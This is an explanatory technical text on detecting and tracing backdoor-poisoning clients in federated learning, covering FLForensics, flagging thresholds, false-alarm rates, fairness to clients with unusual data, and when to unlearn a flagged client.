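Each client is now a point $(s_i, s_i')$, and the server flags clients as follows:

1. It divides each score by the range of that score across all clients, so that neither dominates, and clusters the points with HDBSCAN, the algorithm that FLAME also uses. In the experiments, a cluster needs at least seven members.
2. It treats every cluster with a positive average $s_i$ as suspect.
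3. For each suspect cluster $c_j$, it computes the ratio $r_j$. It also computes a pooled ratio $R$ over all clients in suspect clusters:
$$r_j = \frac{\sum_{i \in c_j} s_i'}{\sum_{i \in c_j} s_i}, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_j \sum_{i \in c_j} s_i'}{\sum_j \sum_{i \in c_j} s_i}$$
4. It flags every suspect cluster with $r_j \le R$.
5. HDBSCAN may leave some clients outside every cluster. The server flags such a client if its own ratio $s_i'/s_i$ is at most $R$.

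Suppose a malicious cluster has average scores (8, 1) and an equally large honest cluster, rich in the target label, has average scores (8, 9). Their ratios are $1/8 = 0.125$ and $9/8 = 1.125$. The pooled ratio is $(1+9)/(8+8) = 0.625$, and the server flags only the malicious cluster because its ratio is below that threshold. The operator does not have to choose the threshold, because the server computes it from the suspect clusters.

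The paper also proves that malicious clients have a smaller gap $s_i' - s_i$ than honest ones, under two main assumptions. The first is that the loss is linear close to the current model. The second is that, in every saved round, a malicious client's update would lower the loss on the target input at least as much as any honest client's update would, and lower the loss on the non-target input no more than the honest client's would. These assumptions are close to the result itself, so the experiments are more useful evidence.

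### How well it worked

The experiments used four image datasets and Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labelled by sentiment. Each experiment had 100 clients, or 40 for ImageNet-Fruits, and 20% of them were malicious. All clients took part in every round, and the server used plain averaging. Data were moderately uneven across clients.

The researchers ran three attacks. In the Scaling attack, clients use the usual backdoor method of adding copies of their own examples with a trigger and a changed label. The default scaling factor was 1, so clients did not enlarge their updates. In the ALIE attack ("a little is enough"), clients use the same poisoned data and solve an optimisation problem to craft the update. In the Edge attack, clients add unusual examples with the wrong label, such as unripe bananas labelled as cucumbers, and need no trigger.

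The table gives the false alarm rate followed by the miss rate for the Scaling attack. The middle column shows FLForensics without the second score.

| Dataset | FLDetector | First score only | FLForensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.8%, 85.0% | 12.5%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 13.8%, 10.0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| MNIST | 3.8%, 5.0% | 12.5%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Sentiment140 | 97.5%, 100% | 12.5%, 0% | 2.5%, 0% |
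| ImageNet-Fruits | 43.8%, 87.5% | 12.5%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Over all three attacks and five datasets, FLForensics flagged no honest clients in 12 of 15 tests and at most 3.8% of them in the others. It missed malicious clients only under the Edge attack, two of 20 on CIFAR-10 and one of eight on ImageNet-Fruits. (The paper's text also mentions a false alarm rate of about 3% for the Edge attack on CIFAR-10, but its table gives zero.)

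With the first score alone, the false alarm rate was between 10% and 16% in 13 of the 15 tests. The usual rate, 12.5%, equals ten of the 80 honest clients, or four of the 32 in ImageNet-Fruits. In the image datasets, the researchers gave extra examples of each label to that many clients, so this variant was probably flagging all the honest clients with extra examples of the target label.

FLDetector did far worse, but it looks for inconsistent clients during training and does not start from a known error. Under the ALIE attack on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it flagged every honest client and no malicious ones. FLDetector always removes the less predictable group, and presumably the honest updates were less predictable than the crafted ones. But its 5% miss rate for the Scaling attack on MNIST is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that FLDetector fundamentally cannot detect data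 poisoning, because the scaling factor was 1, so those clients poisoned their data and otherwise trained normally.

The researchers also adapted two tracing methods from centralised training, where one party holds all the data. Even with access to the clients' raw data, these methods wrongly flagged 10% to 22.5% of honest clients on CIFAR-10.

Tracing matters most when defences during training fail, and whether they failed depended heavily on the dataset. On MNIST, trimmed mean cut the Scaling attack's success rate from 95.0% to 1.3%. On CIFAR-10 it raised the rate from 68.2% to 95.0%, perhaps because it discarded many honest updates that were countering the backdoor. FLForensics still classified every client correctly there. When the server used FLAME, FLForensics wrongly flagged three honest clients, which the researchers attribute to the attack being weaker.

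FLForensics performed only slightly worse in harder conditions. It missed 5% of malicious clients when 40% of all clients were malicious, and 15% with the most uneven data tested. It raised no false alarms in either case. Under a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, it flagged all the malicious clients and five honest ones.

### When the error was an ordinary one

The threshold $R$ is a weighted average of the cluster ratios:

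$$R = \frac{\sum_j W_j\, r_j}{\sum_j W_j}, \qquad W_j = \sum_{i \in c_j} s_i > 0$$

The weights are positive because a suspect cluster has a positive average $s_i$. A weighted average with positive weights cannot be below its smallest value, so the cluster with the lowest ratio always meets the condition $r_j \le R$. FLForensics therefore flags at least one cluster whenever a suspect cluster exists, even if no client did anything wrong.

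Suppose the model mistakes an ordinary photo of a cat for a dog. Two equally large honest clusters that hold many dog photos have scores (6, 5) and (7, 9). Dividing the second score by the first gives ratios of 0.83 and 1.29. The pooled ratio is $14/13 = 1.08$, so the server flags the first cluster, whose ratio is lower. The operator could lose all the clients in that cluster because of a mistake that any classifier might make.

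Section 8 of the paper offers a test for whether the input was a target of an attack at all. The server calls the error ordinary if every suspect cluster satisfies

$$\alpha \le r_j \le \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The researchers chose $\alpha = 0.2$, which gives a range of 0.2 to 5. Both clusters in the cat example fall inside it, so the server should stop without flagging any clients. In the earlier example, the malicious cluster's ratio of 0.125 falls outside the range, so the server goes on to flag clients. In the researchers' trials, the test was right on 96% of 50 misclassified target inputs and 98% of 50 ordinary errors.

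These rates are less reassuring if ordinary errors are much more common than attacks. Suppose users report 10,000 errors, of which 100 come from a backdoor. The test identifies 96 of these, but it also marks 2% of the 9,900 ordinary errors, or 198, as targeted. Two thirds of the errors that reach the flagging step would then be ordinary, and most of them would cause some honest clients to be removed. The choice of $\alpha$ also matters, because a malicious cluster with scores (8, 2) has a ratio of 0.25, and the test would classify the attack as an ordinary error.

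In two of the paper's experiments, the backdoor did not work, and FLForensics flagged ten of the 80 honest clients and none of the 20 malicious ones each time. One experiment used a 2×2-pixel trigger with an attack success rate of 0.1%, and the other used a black trigger that never worked. All the paper's experiments included malicious clients, who made up at least 10% of the federation, so the results do not show how often FLForensics flags anyone in a federation with no attackers.

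For the same reason, FLForensics could not identify the malicious clients behind untargeted attacks, where the reported input is no more special than the comparison input. The FLForensics paper reports this failure and leaves the problem to future work.

### Small groups and awkward scores

The pooled ratio works best when there is one malicious cluster and one honest cluster. A single corrupted client cannot form a cluster of seven. Suppose the clinic with the swapped codes scores (8, 1) and HDBSCAN leaves it outside the clusters. Suppose also that the only suspect cluster is ten honest hospitals that hold many examples of the wrong label and score (8, 9). The clinic's scores do not count towards $R$, so $R$ equals the hospitals' own ratio of 1.125. The server correctly flags the clinic but also flags all ten hospitals, because their ratio equals the threshold. The researchers avoided such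 small groups on ImageNet-Fruits, where only eight clients were malicious, by entering every client's scores twice before clustering.

Malicious clients may also split into several clusters, as in an example the paper illustrates. If two equally large malicious clusters score (8, 1) and (8, 3) and no honest cluster is suspect, $R$ is $4/16 = 0.25$. The second cluster's ratio is 0.375, which is above $R$, so its clients are not identified as malicious.

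Negative scores can also make the server flag the wrong clients, because the published pseudocode does not check that $s_i$ is positive in the step for clients outside the clusters. A client with scores (−2, 4) pushed the model away from the error, but its ratio is −2, so the server would usually flag it. An implementation should exclude clients whose $s_i$ is not positive before this step.

The proof that ratios separate malicious from honest clients also has a gap here, because it tacitly assumes that a malicious client's $s_i'$ is not negative. Suppose a malicious cluster has scores $(s_i, s_i')$ of (8, −2) and an equally large honest cluster has (1, −1.5). These scores satisfy the proof's stated assumptions, but the ratios are −0.25 and −1.5 and the pooled ratio is −0.39, so the server flags the honest cluster and clears the malicious one. The difference $s_i' - s_i$ ranks them correctly,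 at −10 and −2.5. Clusters whose first score is barely above zero are most at risk of being misclassified, because dividing by a small number can produce almost any ratio. The good results on five datasets suggest that such cases are uncommon when an attack is strong, but an operator could use the same scores to check the differences alongside the ratios.

### Attackers who prepare for tracing

The researchers argue that whatever helps attackers escape FLForensics also weakens the attack. Most of their experiments on CIFAR-10 support this. When malicious clients attacked in each round with a probability of 50%, the attack success rate was 54.5% and FLForensics missed two of the 20 malicious clients. At a probability of 20%, the success rate fell to 20.0%, but FLForensics missed seven. That lower rate may still be enough for an attacker who can try again after a failure.

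When malicious clients attacked in every tenth round, their attack success rate was 11.6%. FLForensics identified all of them but also wrongly flagged ten honest clients. The server also saved every tenth round, so the attacks presumably fell on saved rounds, which makes them easier to trace.

The paper varies how often clients attack and what the trigger looks like, but an attacker could instead manipulate the second score, $s_i'$. Malicious clients who know that the server uses an image of random pixels could add noise images with the target label to their training data. This would raise their $s_i'$, as if they were honest clients with many examples of that label. If it moved their scores from (8, 1) to (8, 10), while the honest cluster stayed at (8, 9), the pooled ratio would be 1.19. The server would then flag the honest cluster, at 1.125, and clear the attackers, at 1.25. This attack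 falls outside the paper's definition, so the proof does not cover it, and adding a few noise images might not weaken the backdoor.

Replacing the noise with a genuine image of the target class would block this trick, and the genuine image worked about as well in the experiments. Attackers with many genuine examples of that class could still raise their second score by training on those examples.

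*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) demonstrates a related manipulation of scores that credit each client for how much it improves the model. The malicious client ranked last without the attack. When it crafted its updates to gain credit, it rose into the upper half of the ranking, and the honest clients' relative credit changed too. FLForensics measures something else, but it also relies on updates that the attacker wrote.

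Someone could also try to get an honest hospital expelled by crafting an image that the model misclassifies because of what it learned from that hospital, then reporting it as a suspected attack. The paper leaves such crafted inputs to future work. Until someone tests them, an operator should confirm that the reported input came from real use, and should trace several inputs that seem to share a cause. If a real backdoor is responsible, the traces should identify mostly the same clients.

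## Setting the threshold for flagging a client

The server flags a client by comparing its score with a cut-off. A low cut-off catches more corrupted clients but also flags more honest ones, and how much each kind of error matters depends on what the operator does with flagged clients. In many methods a default setting determines the cut-off, and some of these defaults flag honest clients in every round, even when nobody is attacking.

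### How different cut-offs treat the same scores

Suppose ten clients take part in a round, all of them honest, and a detector gives them evenly spaced suspicion scores of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and so on up to 1.7. In a second round, the last client happens to hold rare data and scores 2.6 instead of 1.7. Five common rules give these results:

| Rule | Clients flagged, round 1 | Clients flagged, round 2 |
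|---|---|---|
| Fixed: flag scores above 2.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Median: flag scores above the median | 5 | 5 |
| Percentile: flag scores above the 85th percentile | 2 | 2 |
| Clustering: split the scores in two with k-means, flag the higher group | 5 | 1 |
| Deviation: flag scores far above the median | 0 | 1 |

The median and percentile rules flag a set share of clients regardless of their scores. K-means with two groups flags a varying number, but always at least one. Only the fixed and deviation rules can flag no clients.

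If a rule always flags a share $s$ of the clients and a smaller share $a$ is corrupted, then even with perfect scores it flags at least

$$\frac{s-a}{1-a}$$

of the honest ones. With 30% corrupted clients, the median rule flags at least 29% of the honest clients. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, tested Multi-Krum with ten clients per round, one of them corrupted, and set it to keep five. It rejected the corrupted client 43% of the time. The other 4.57 rejections per round had to fall on the nine honest clients, which is 50.8%, exactly the false alarm rate the paper reports. Catching the corrupted client every time would have lowered it only to 44%.

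The method of Parsa and colleagues has the same limitation, since it always leaves out at least a preset number of clients.

A fixed cut-off avoids this, but only works if the scores keep the same scale. If every score in the first round doubled, perhaps because clients trained for longer, seven of the ten honest clients would exceed a cut-off of 2.0. Fixed cut-offs suit scores with a natural scale, such as FLTrust's cosine similarity.

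The deviation rule adjusts to the scale by measuring it. It takes each score's distance from the median, and the median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The cut-off is

$$\theta = \text{median} + k \cdot 1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}$$

where 1.4826 makes the MAD match the standard deviation when scores follow a bell curve. In the first round, the median is 1.25 and the MAD is 0.25, so with $k=3$ the cut-off is 2.36.

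Using the mean and standard deviation instead would not work here. Among $n$ values, none can lie more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from the mean, because an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation. For ten clients the limit is 2.85, so a rule that flags values more than three standard deviations above the mean would never flag any client.

The MAD is harder to inflate, but enough attackers can still do it. Suppose six honest clients score 0.8 to 1.3 and four attackers score 3.0. The MAD rises to 0.40 and the cut-off to 3.03, so the rule misses all four attackers. With seven honest clients and three attackers, the cut-off is 2.58 and the rule catches all three. The rule can also be too sensitive when honest clients are very similar. If nine clients score between 1.00 and 1.04, a tenth at 1.10 exceeds the cut-off. Setting a fixed minimum cut-off prevents this.

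Methods that keep the largest cluster of clients can in principle keep everyone, but the minimum cluster size determines how many honest clients they can reject. FLAME requires a cluster with more than half of the clients, so if all 100 clients are honest, it can reject up to 49 of them. If 30 of the 100 are corrupted and the cluster contains none of them, it can reject at most 19 of the 70 honest ones. The maximum false alarm rate is therefore much higher when nobody is attacking (49%) than in this attack (27%).

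### FedMAST as a worked case

FedMAST, the backdoor defence that Subramanian and colleagues published in September 2026, combines several of these rules. The server computes 22 measures of each update, such as its length, its direction relative to the other updates, and the proportion of it that falls in the final layer. It expresses each measure as a number of scaled MADs from the round's median. From these it builds three scores:

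- The round score is high if related measures are extreme compared with the other clients in the round.
- The pair score combines two measures that are hard to disguise together, using $\sqrt{z_a^2+z_b^2}$, where $z_a$ and $z_b$ are their distances from the median.
- The history score compares the update with updates that the server accepted in the past.

Each score has its own deviation cut-off with $k=3$, and the server normally rejects a client that exceeds at least two of the three. A fourth score tracks slow changes in the structure of a client's updates across rounds. Its cut-off is the 85th percentile of the scores of all clients seen at least five times, but never below 0.5. The server rejects any client above this cut-off, whatever its other scores. FedMAST also splits the clients into two groups when one group lies much further from the accepted history, and it tries to keep at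 least five of the ten clients in each round.

FedMAST rejected between 4% and 24% of honest updates in its main tests on CIFAR-10, which ran for 200 rounds with ten of 100 clients in each. If honest scores followed a bell curve, a cut-off three standard deviations above the mean would flag only about 0.13% of them. Each score is the maximum over many measures, so an honest client has many chances to look extreme, and a MAD computed from ten values is unreliable. Requiring two of the three scores to agree helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because all three use the same 22 measures and an honest client that exceeds one cut-off is likely to exceed another. With independent errors, if each score flagged 10% of honest clients, at least two would agree on only 2.8%.

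The table combines the paper's figures for six backdoor attacks with the share of rejections that were correct, which follows from them.

| Attack | Corrupted clients among the ten | Honest updates rejected | Corrupted updates accepted | Rejections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain and Scale (enlarged updates) | 1 | 16.3% | 3.5% | 40% |
| Neurotoxin (changes parameters honest clients rarely use) | 1 | 10.4% | 0% | 52% |
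| BC-Layers (poisons only a few layers) | 1 | 15.4% | 0% | 42% |
| LGA (imitates honest directions layer by layer) | 3 | 23.8% | 7.7% | 59% |
| DBA (splits the trigger among clients) | 4 | 4.2% | 0% | 93% |
| 3DFed (gives clients different roles, including decoys) | 3 | 9.8% | 0% | 78% |

It worked as a defence, keeping the average attack success rate at 1.5% and accuracy at about 95%. Under LGA, FLAME had a similar false alarm rate (26%) but accepted half of the corrupted updates. Still, only 9% of the rounds with an LGA attack ended with every corrupted update rejected and every honest one accepted.

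The DBA run gives an estimate of FedMAST's false alarm rate with no attackers. The attack began only after the simulator had found all four attacking clients. During the attack, 98.9% of rounds had no errors, but the false alarm rate over the whole run was 4.2%. These figures fit a run of 25 attack-free rounds and then 175 rounds under attack, with 55 honest updates wrongly rejected. Nearly all of those rejections must have come in the first 25 rounds, when honest clients sent 250 updates, so the false alarm rate without an attack was around 20%. The server probably separated the two groups easily once four clients differed sharply from the rest. Before that, the clients that differed most from the others were honest.

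Removing the fourth score, which uses the percentile rule, did not reduce false alarms under LGA. The rate was 25% without it, compared with 23% for the full method, and the share of corrupted updates caught fell from 99.7% to 29.6%. A cut-off that flags a set share of updates can therefore be worth having when no other score detects the attack.

In its main tests, FedMAST also had a history of 50 rounds without attackers, which many operators could not guarantee. Without that history, the server accepted the corrupted updates in the first two rounds, and the attack success rate reached 20%. It rejected all 98 corrupted updates that followed.

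### False alarms when nobody attacks

An attack-free run is the clearest test of a threshold, because every flag is a false alarm. Dou and colleagues tested nine detectors this way, including two versions of their own SafeFL. The table gives the false alarm rates on CIFAR-10, their range over all five datasets, and the error rates under the Scaling attack, in which 30 of 100 clients plant a backdoor and enlarge their updates.

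| Detector | False alarms, no attack, CIFAR-10 | False alarms, no attack, five datasets | False alarms, Scaling attack, CIFAR-10 | Misses, Scaling attack, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 43% | 35–44% | 20% | 7% |
| FLDetector | 35% | 32–48% | 0% | 0% |
| FedREDefense | 22% | 7–26% | 13% | 12% |
| FreqFed | 19% | 11–19% | 16% | 17% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 11–25% | 18% | 41% |
| SafeFL-ML | 6% | 1–8% | 12% | 3% |
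| BackdoorIndicator | 5% | 3–14% | 9% | 0% |
| DeepSight | 0% | 0–8% | 12% | 12% |
| SafeFL-CL | 0% | 0–2% | 0% | 0% |

FLAME and FLDetector made far more false alarms without an attack than with one. FLAME's false alarm figures are consistent with its requirement that a cluster contain just over half of the clients.

There are three reasons to be careful with these numbers. Dou and colleagues were testing competitors to their own method, and the best results are SafeFL's. The last two columns above also reverse the paper's labels, because the published error rates match the published accuracy only if its false positive and false negative columns are swapped. With 30% corrupted clients, accuracy should be

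$$1 - (0.7 \times \text{false alarm rate} + 0.3 \times \text{miss rate})$$

For FLAME under the Scaling attack, the paper reports a false positive rate of 0.07, a false negative rate of 0.20 and an accuracy of 0.84. Those rates would give an accuracy of 0.89, while swapping them gives 0.84. In another test, on the image dataset STL-10, the paper reports a false positive rate of 1.00, a false negative rate of 0.00 and an accuracy of 0.70 for FLDetector. Those rates mean that FLDetector flagged every client, which would give an accuracy of 0.30. It would have an accuracy of 0.70 if it had flagged no clients.

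The third problem is that SafeFL-ML's median rule fits neither its attack-free results nor its results under attack. Without an attack, the rule would flag half of the honest clients, but the paper's accuracy of 94% implies that it flagged 6%. The code may have used a different rule from the one in the paper.

Independent comparisons are scarce. Subramanian and colleagues also tested FLAME on CIFAR-10 under a DBA attack and measured a false alarm rate of 18%, against 23% for Dou and colleagues (with the columns swapped). These rates are reasonably close given the different set-ups, though both teams were promoting their own defences. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022), in *Blades*, built a shared benchmark suite because the field had no comprehensive one, and re-ran representative attacks and defences in about 1,500 trials. An operator could use such a suite to test candidate detectors on attack-free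 data before choosing one. If a detector flags none of 300 independent honest updates, its false alarm rate is probably below 1%, since a detector with a 1% rate would flag at least one of them 95% of the time.

### How many flags are correct

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the clients it flags. Suppose 5 of 100 clients are corrupted, and a detector catches 90% of corrupted clients and flags 10% of honest ones. On average it flags 4.5 corrupted clients and 9.5 honest ones, so only 32% of its flags are correct. In general, if a share $a$ of clients is corrupted, the share of correct flags is

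$$\frac{a\,(1-\text{miss rate})}{a\,(1-\text{miss rate}) + (1-a)\,\text{false alarm rate}}$$

The same detector gives very different results as $a$ changes:

| Corrupted clients | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 30% | 79% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

Most experiments use shares near the top of this table. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that real systems are near the bottom. Earlier work on untargeted attacks assumed that 20 to 50% of clients were compromised. For large federations of phones, the paper considers 0.1% a realistic maximum if the attacker can only poison data, and 0.01% if the attacker has to break into devices and alter updates. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of its clients. Phones cost around \$25 each, and an attacker with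 a large hidden botnet could make money more easily from bank fraud or ransomware.

Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which runs Gboard, so they know these systems well but also have an interest in making them look safe. The estimate also assumes that the operator already keeps out fake accounts. A later paper, *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024), separates attackers who take over real devices, who control under 1% of clients, from attackers who create fake clients, who can control over 10% in systems with weak account checks, such as applications built on third-party software. It also describes a mixed attack, in which an attacker compromises a few real devices, trains a generative model on their data and uses it to supply many fake clients with realistic examples. Houmansadr is an author of both papers, so the later one refines the first estimate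 more than it disputes it.

Neither estimate includes honest mistakes. The clinic with the swapped diagnosis codes is also a corrupted client, and in a federation of ten hospitals it makes up 10% of the clients. An operator who wants to find labelling errors as well as attacks should expect a higher share of corrupted clients than the share of attackers alone.

At 0.1% corrupted clients, a detector that catches 90% of them needs a false alarm rate below 0.09% for half of its flags to be correct. None of the rates reported above is shown to be that low, so flagging clients in such a federation may do more harm than the attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients whose data differed. Plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy, and limiting the size of each update did not lower it. Multi-Krum reached 86.2%, but Krum, which keeps one update per round,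 reached only 46.9%. In contrast, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered the accuracy of plain averaging by only 1.5 percentage points.

They conclude that simple defences are enough, which seems right for data poisoning. But when 0.01% of clients directly manipulated their updates, accuracy on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, fell from 83.4% to 73.4% with plain averaging. This loss is too large to ignore, although limiting the size of updates prevents most of it. Their experiments cover only untargeted attacks, so they provide little evidence about how many clients an attacker needs for a backdoor.

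### Testing the same client every round

A detector that runs every round has many chances to flag an honest client by mistake. With a false alarm rate of 1% per round and 200 independent rounds, the chance of at least one flag is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or 87%. A server that expels clients at the first flag would lose most of its honest clients. A phone that joins 4% of the rounds is tested only eight times, so its chance of being flagged falls to 8%.

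To keep the chance of any false flag over 200 rounds at 5%, the operator would have to lower the false alarm rate to 0.026% per round. If the scores follow a bell curve, this raises the cut-off from 2.3 to 3.5 standard deviations above the honest clients' average. If a corrupted client's scores average 3 standard deviations above that average, the stricter cut-off catches it in 32% of rounds instead of 75%. A client that attacks every round still has an 85% chance of being flagged within five rounds, so a strict threshold mainly delays detection. The delay matters most for backdoors, which may take only a few rounds to plant.

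The operator can instead require several flags before acting. If a detector flags an honest client in 5% of rounds, the chance of at least three flags in five independent rounds is 0.12%. Over 200 rounds, divided into 40 blocks of five, the client has a 4.5% chance of reaching three flags in at least one block. A corrupted client that the detector catches in 90% of rounds has a 99% chance of reaching three flags in any given block.

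These calculations assume that an honest client's false alarms are independent, as they would be if they came from random batches of data. But a client whose data are always unusual gets a high score every time. Subramanian and colleagues found this pattern in FedMAST's errors. Across the six attacks, five groups of client data accounted for 33% of all false rejections, though they supplied 6.5% of honest updates. The server rejected 69% of the honest updates from these groups, compared with 13.5% of honest updates overall.

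If clients were expelled only after at least three flags in five rounds, a client with a 13.5% chance of being flagged in each round would have a 2% chance of expulsion, and one with a 69% chance would have an 83% chance. Compared with expelling on a single round's result, the rule makes expulsion less likely for clients that the detector flags less than half the time and more likely for those it flags more than half the time. It therefore reduces random errors but makes systematic ones worse, because honest clients that are usually flagged and corrupted clients that are usually missed are misjudged more often.

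*FLDetector* averages its score over rounds, which has much the same effect. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) suggests, for future work, a similar count of how often the server sampled a client but left out its update. The server could treat a high count as a possible sign of malice and sample that client less often. In the FedMAST runs, the five groups of honest clients would have had some of the highest counts. SafeFL is gentler and skips a flagged client for only one round, but a client flagged in almost every round contributes almost nothing under either policy.

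### Who loses when the threshold is wrong

Rules that reject distant updates assume that honest clients have similar data. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023), a survey and benchmark, concludes that these rules do not suit federations where clients' data differ. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) makes the same criticism and proposes remote attestation, in which a device proves to the server which software it is running. Attestation would avoid judging clients by how unusual their updates are, but the clinic with the swapped codes would pass because it runs the correct software.

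Unusual clients are often people or institutions that the model already serves badly. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) reports a finding by Touat and colleagues that standard robust methods can filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, and that this particularly affects minority groups. For example, if a skin-cancer federation excludes the two clinics that serve mostly patients with dark skin, the model will probably get worse at diagnosing those patients, and the clinics' later updates will differ even more from the rest.

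Overall accuracy can hide the harm that excluding clients does to a small group. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the test set, and excluding its clients lowers the model's accuracy on that group from 85% to 45%. If accuracy on everyone else stays at 90%, overall accuracy falls only from 89.75% to 87.75%. An operator might well accept a two-point loss for better security without knowing that the model now gets most of that group's test examples wrong.

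FedMAST's results have the same weakness. In an LGA test with very uneven data, the server rejected five honest clients 83% of the time, yet accuracy fell by about half a percentage point, from 95.74% before the attack to 95.26% at the end. In the main LGA test, the attack began in round 20. If it also began then in this test, the model was accurate after 19 rounds, so training probably started from a model that had already learned the task and had little left to learn from the excluded clients. CIFAR-10's test set is divided equally among ten classes, so if the whole drop had fallen on one class, accuracy on that class would have fallen by about five points.

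In that test, the five clients had a class mix close to the average. Their most common class made up 43.3% of their data, compared with 45.9% across all clients. An operator looking only at class counts would not have predicted which clients the server would keep rejecting.

Sometimes the loss is large enough to noticeably lower overall accuracy. *Fed-Credit* (2024), which proposes a rival defence, tested several rules without attackers on MNIST data divided unevenly among clients. FLTrust reached 72.3%, Krum 85.3% and Multi-Krum 93.1%, while plain averaging, the median and the trimmed mean all reached about 96%. Multi-Krum's loss of about three points is much larger than the 0.4 points that Shejwalkar and colleagues measured, perhaps because the loss depends on how many clients the operator tells the rule to drop.

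Subramanian and colleagues suggest calibrating the detector separately for each client, which would help an honest client whose updates are unusual in the same way every time. But a client that was corrupted from the start would also get a threshold that fits its behaviour, so the clinic with the swapped codes would escape detection, as it does with FLDetector. It is safer to use separate records to measure false alarms for each client. If the server flags a few clients in most rounds and rarely flags the rest, the operator should examine those few in other ways, such as testing their models on held-out examples of the classes they hold, before treating the flags as evidence of an attack.

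## Deciding whether to unlearn a flagged client

Unlearning is the most drastic response an operator can choose for a flagged client. How much evidence it needs depends on how harmful it would be to unlearn a sound client or to keep a corrupted one. Several milder responses are easy to reverse.

### From watching a client to unlearning it

| Response | What the server does | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
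| Watch | Uses the client's updates as before but tests it more often | Nothing to undo |
| Down-weight | Gives the client's updates less weight | Restore the weight |
| Skip | Ignores the client's update for one round | Ends by itself |
| Quarantine | Accepts no new updates from the client | Readmit the client, which has missed some rounds |
| Unlearn | Removes the influence of the client's past updates | Return to a saved model, or train on the client's data again |

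SafeFL skips flagged clients but never expels them. Dou and colleagues explain that malicious clients may attack only in some rounds and that permanent removal could exclude honest clients. In their test without attackers on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the clustering version of SafeFL wrongly flagged 2% of clients per round. If those errors fell on clients at random, expelling clients at the first flag would have removed nearly all the honest ones over the 2,000 rounds of training.

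Intermittent attacks are a weaker reason, because an attacker who can return every round has many chances to evade detection. DeepSight, another detector in the same tests, missed 12% of corrupted updates under the Scaling attack on CIFAR-10. At that rate, an attacker who submitted a corrupted update in each of 1,500 rounds would get about 180 into the model.

Liu and Papadimitratos measured how much each stronger response adds. In their simulations, 30 of 100 vehicles relabelled dangerous road surfaces as safe ones, for example water as dry. The table averages their results for two neural networks and three classification tasks.

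| Response | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Skip flagged updates | 11.2% |
| Also exclude repeat offenders | 5.9% |
| Also subtract their past updates | 3.6% |
| No attackers, plain averaging | 5.8% |

Exclusion alone brought the error almost back to normal, because the honest vehicles had correctly labelled pictures of the same surfaces and their training kept correcting the model. Subtraction pushed the error below normal, presumably because it moved the model further from the attackers' label than the attackers had moved it towards that label. With a backdoor, the retained clients have no correctly labelled examples of the attacked inputs, so exclusion alone would probably leave more damage.

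### When unlearning is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged client is corrupted. Three costs matter, measured in any common unit:

- $M$ is the cost of leaving the corruption in the model.
- $F$ is the cost of removing an honest client.
- $U$ is the cost of the unlearning itself.

If the operator does nothing, the expected cost is $pM$. If the operator unlearns the client, the cost is $U$ plus an expected loss of $(1-p)F$. Unlearning is cheaper when

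$$pM > U + (1-p)F, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{F+U}{M+F}$$

With $M = 100$, $F = 10$ and $U = 20$, the bar is $30/110$, or 27%. In the earlier example, 5 of 100 clients are corrupted, and the detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of honest clients. A client flagged once then has a 32% chance of being corrupted. This is above the bar, so the rule is to unlearn. Two thirds of the clients removed this way would be honest, but unlearning is still the better choice because leaving corruption in is ten times as harmful as losing an honest client.

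The bar moves a lot when the costs change:

| Situation | $M$ | $F$ | $U$ | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 20 | 27% |
| The client holds rare classes | 100 | 50 | 20 | 47% |
| Unlearning is nearly free | 100 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Quarantine already prevents half the damage | 50 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Unlearning costs as much as the damage | 100 | 10 | 100 | 100% |

$M$ should include only damage that unlearning would prevent. If quarantine stops the client from doing further harm, $M$ is the damage caused by what remains in the model. In the road-surface tests, little of the targeted error remained after exclusion, so a resource-intensive unlearning method would have been hard to justify.

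$F$ depends on what the client contributed. *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* notes that unlearning can hurt the model most when it removes high-value or long-term participants. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) adds that removing very informative data, or handling many removals at once, may make the model generalise substantially worse. It also notes that removal and verification delay the release of a stable model, and this delay belongs in $U$.

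Applying the rule to one client at a time can underestimate $F$. In the federation of 60 adult and 40 children's hospitals, removing one children's hospital does little harm because 39 others have similar patients, but removing all 40 could ruin the model for children.

$U$ behaves in the opposite way, because retraining without five clients costs about as much as retraining without one. If $k$ clients are equally suspect and share the cost, the bar becomes

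$$p > \frac{F + U/k}{M+F}$$

For five clients, this gives $14/110$, or 13%. An operator can therefore quarantine suspects as they appear and decide about them together.

The same reasoning shows when down-weighting makes sense. Let $M$ and $F$ now be the costs for the next round only, and suppose the client keeps a share $w$ of its normal weight. If harm and benefit are both proportional to the weight, the expected cost is

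$$pMw + (1-p)F(1-w)$$

This is linear in $w$, so it is always lowest at full weight or none. Down-weighting is better only if the relationship is nonlinear, for example because the model can learn most of what is useful from a small amount of rare data.

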